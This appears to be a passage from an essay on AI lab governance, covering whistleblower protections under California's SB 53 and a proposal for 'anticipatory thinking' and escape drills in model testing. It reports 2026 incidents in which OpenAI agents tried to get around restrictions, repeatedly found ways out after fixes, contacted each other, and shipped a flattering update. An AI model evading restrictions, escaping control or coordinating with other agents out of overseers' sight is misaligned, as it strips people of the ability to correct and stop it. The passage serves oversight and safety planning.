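Until 2024, OpenAI asked departing employees to sign agreements that barred them from criticizing the company, and those who refused risked losing shares they had already earned. After Vox reported this in May 2024, OpenAI dropped the terms and released former staff from them. The following month, 13 current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published an open letter, *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. They pointed out that whistleblower laws mostly cover illegal conduct, and many of the dangers that worried them were not yet illegal. They asked the companies for an anonymous way to raise concerns with their boards, regulators and independent experts.

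California adopted part of this idea in SB 53, a law that took effect in January 2026. It bars frontier developers from punishing certain employees for telling the authorities or their managers about a specific and substantial danger of catastrophe. The law defines catastrophe as an incident that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion in damage. Large developers must also provide an anonymous reporting channel, give monthly updates to anyone who uses it, and share the reports with directors at least once a quarter.

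These protections would probably not have changed the outcome at OpenAI. The flattering update fell far below the law's threshold, and the testers had already told the people who could stop it. In late May 2026, the relevant leaders did not understand what the agents' behavior meant, so an employee who saw it might not have thought of a catastrophe either. Even if someone had filed a report, a quarterly summary could have arrived too late, because the attack began only about six weeks after the first sightings.

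The law's special protections also cover only employees whose job is to assess or manage the risk of serious safety incidents. A researcher who notices something odd while running capability tests might not be covered, although an older California law protects any employee who reports suspected lawbreaking. Legal protection is most useful when a company knows about a danger and wants to hide it. When the information stays with the wrong team, staff need an easy way to pass it on and a named person who has to reply. OpenAI's August 2026 rules come closer to providing both.

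### Anticipatory thinking in testing

In *Cyber attacks?*, published in September 2026, management scholars Blanchette and Vaast propose using any slowdown to improve how labs think about failures that have not happened yet. They argue that labs should make structured "anticipatory thinking" about unlikely but very harmful failures a regular part of testing and governance, instead of repeatedly waiting for a breach and then patching it.

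Patching works for failures that recur. OpenAI gave some staff limited, monitored access to a model that could work alone for long periods, and the model tried to get around its restrictions. The company paused access, wrote new tests based on the incident, improved the model and then restored access, according to a passage quoted in the newsletter thezvi. OpenAI reported that doing better on tests drawn from real incidents led to safer behavior in use. It responded to this warning while the consequences were still small.

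The method is less useful against new kinds of failure. OpenAI repaired its systems after July 5, but the agents found another way out within days. It tightened them again in August, but in September another agent found a gap that the improvements had missed. This supports Blanchette and Vaast's criticism, although it does not show that their alternative would have done better. They argue for their alternative but report no trial of it, and the evidence on related techniques such as the premortem is limited.

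Labs could make the idea more concrete by borrowing from the method for warning of surprise attack that the 9/11 Commission described. Before a risky test, the team would write down the worst things the model might do, the signs that would appear first in its records, and the name of the person who must stop the test if those signs appear. A list for OpenAI's summer tests might have included agents contacting each other, since the company had trained its models to work in teams and already knew they could cooperate. With such a list, staff would have had less need to work out what the behavior meant during an incident.

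A lab can also test its response without waiting for a model to misbehave. It could simulate an escape without warning the on-call staff, then measure how long they take to notice it, reach someone with authority and stop the run. Such a drill in early September might have shown OpenAI that its automatic shutdown did not work.
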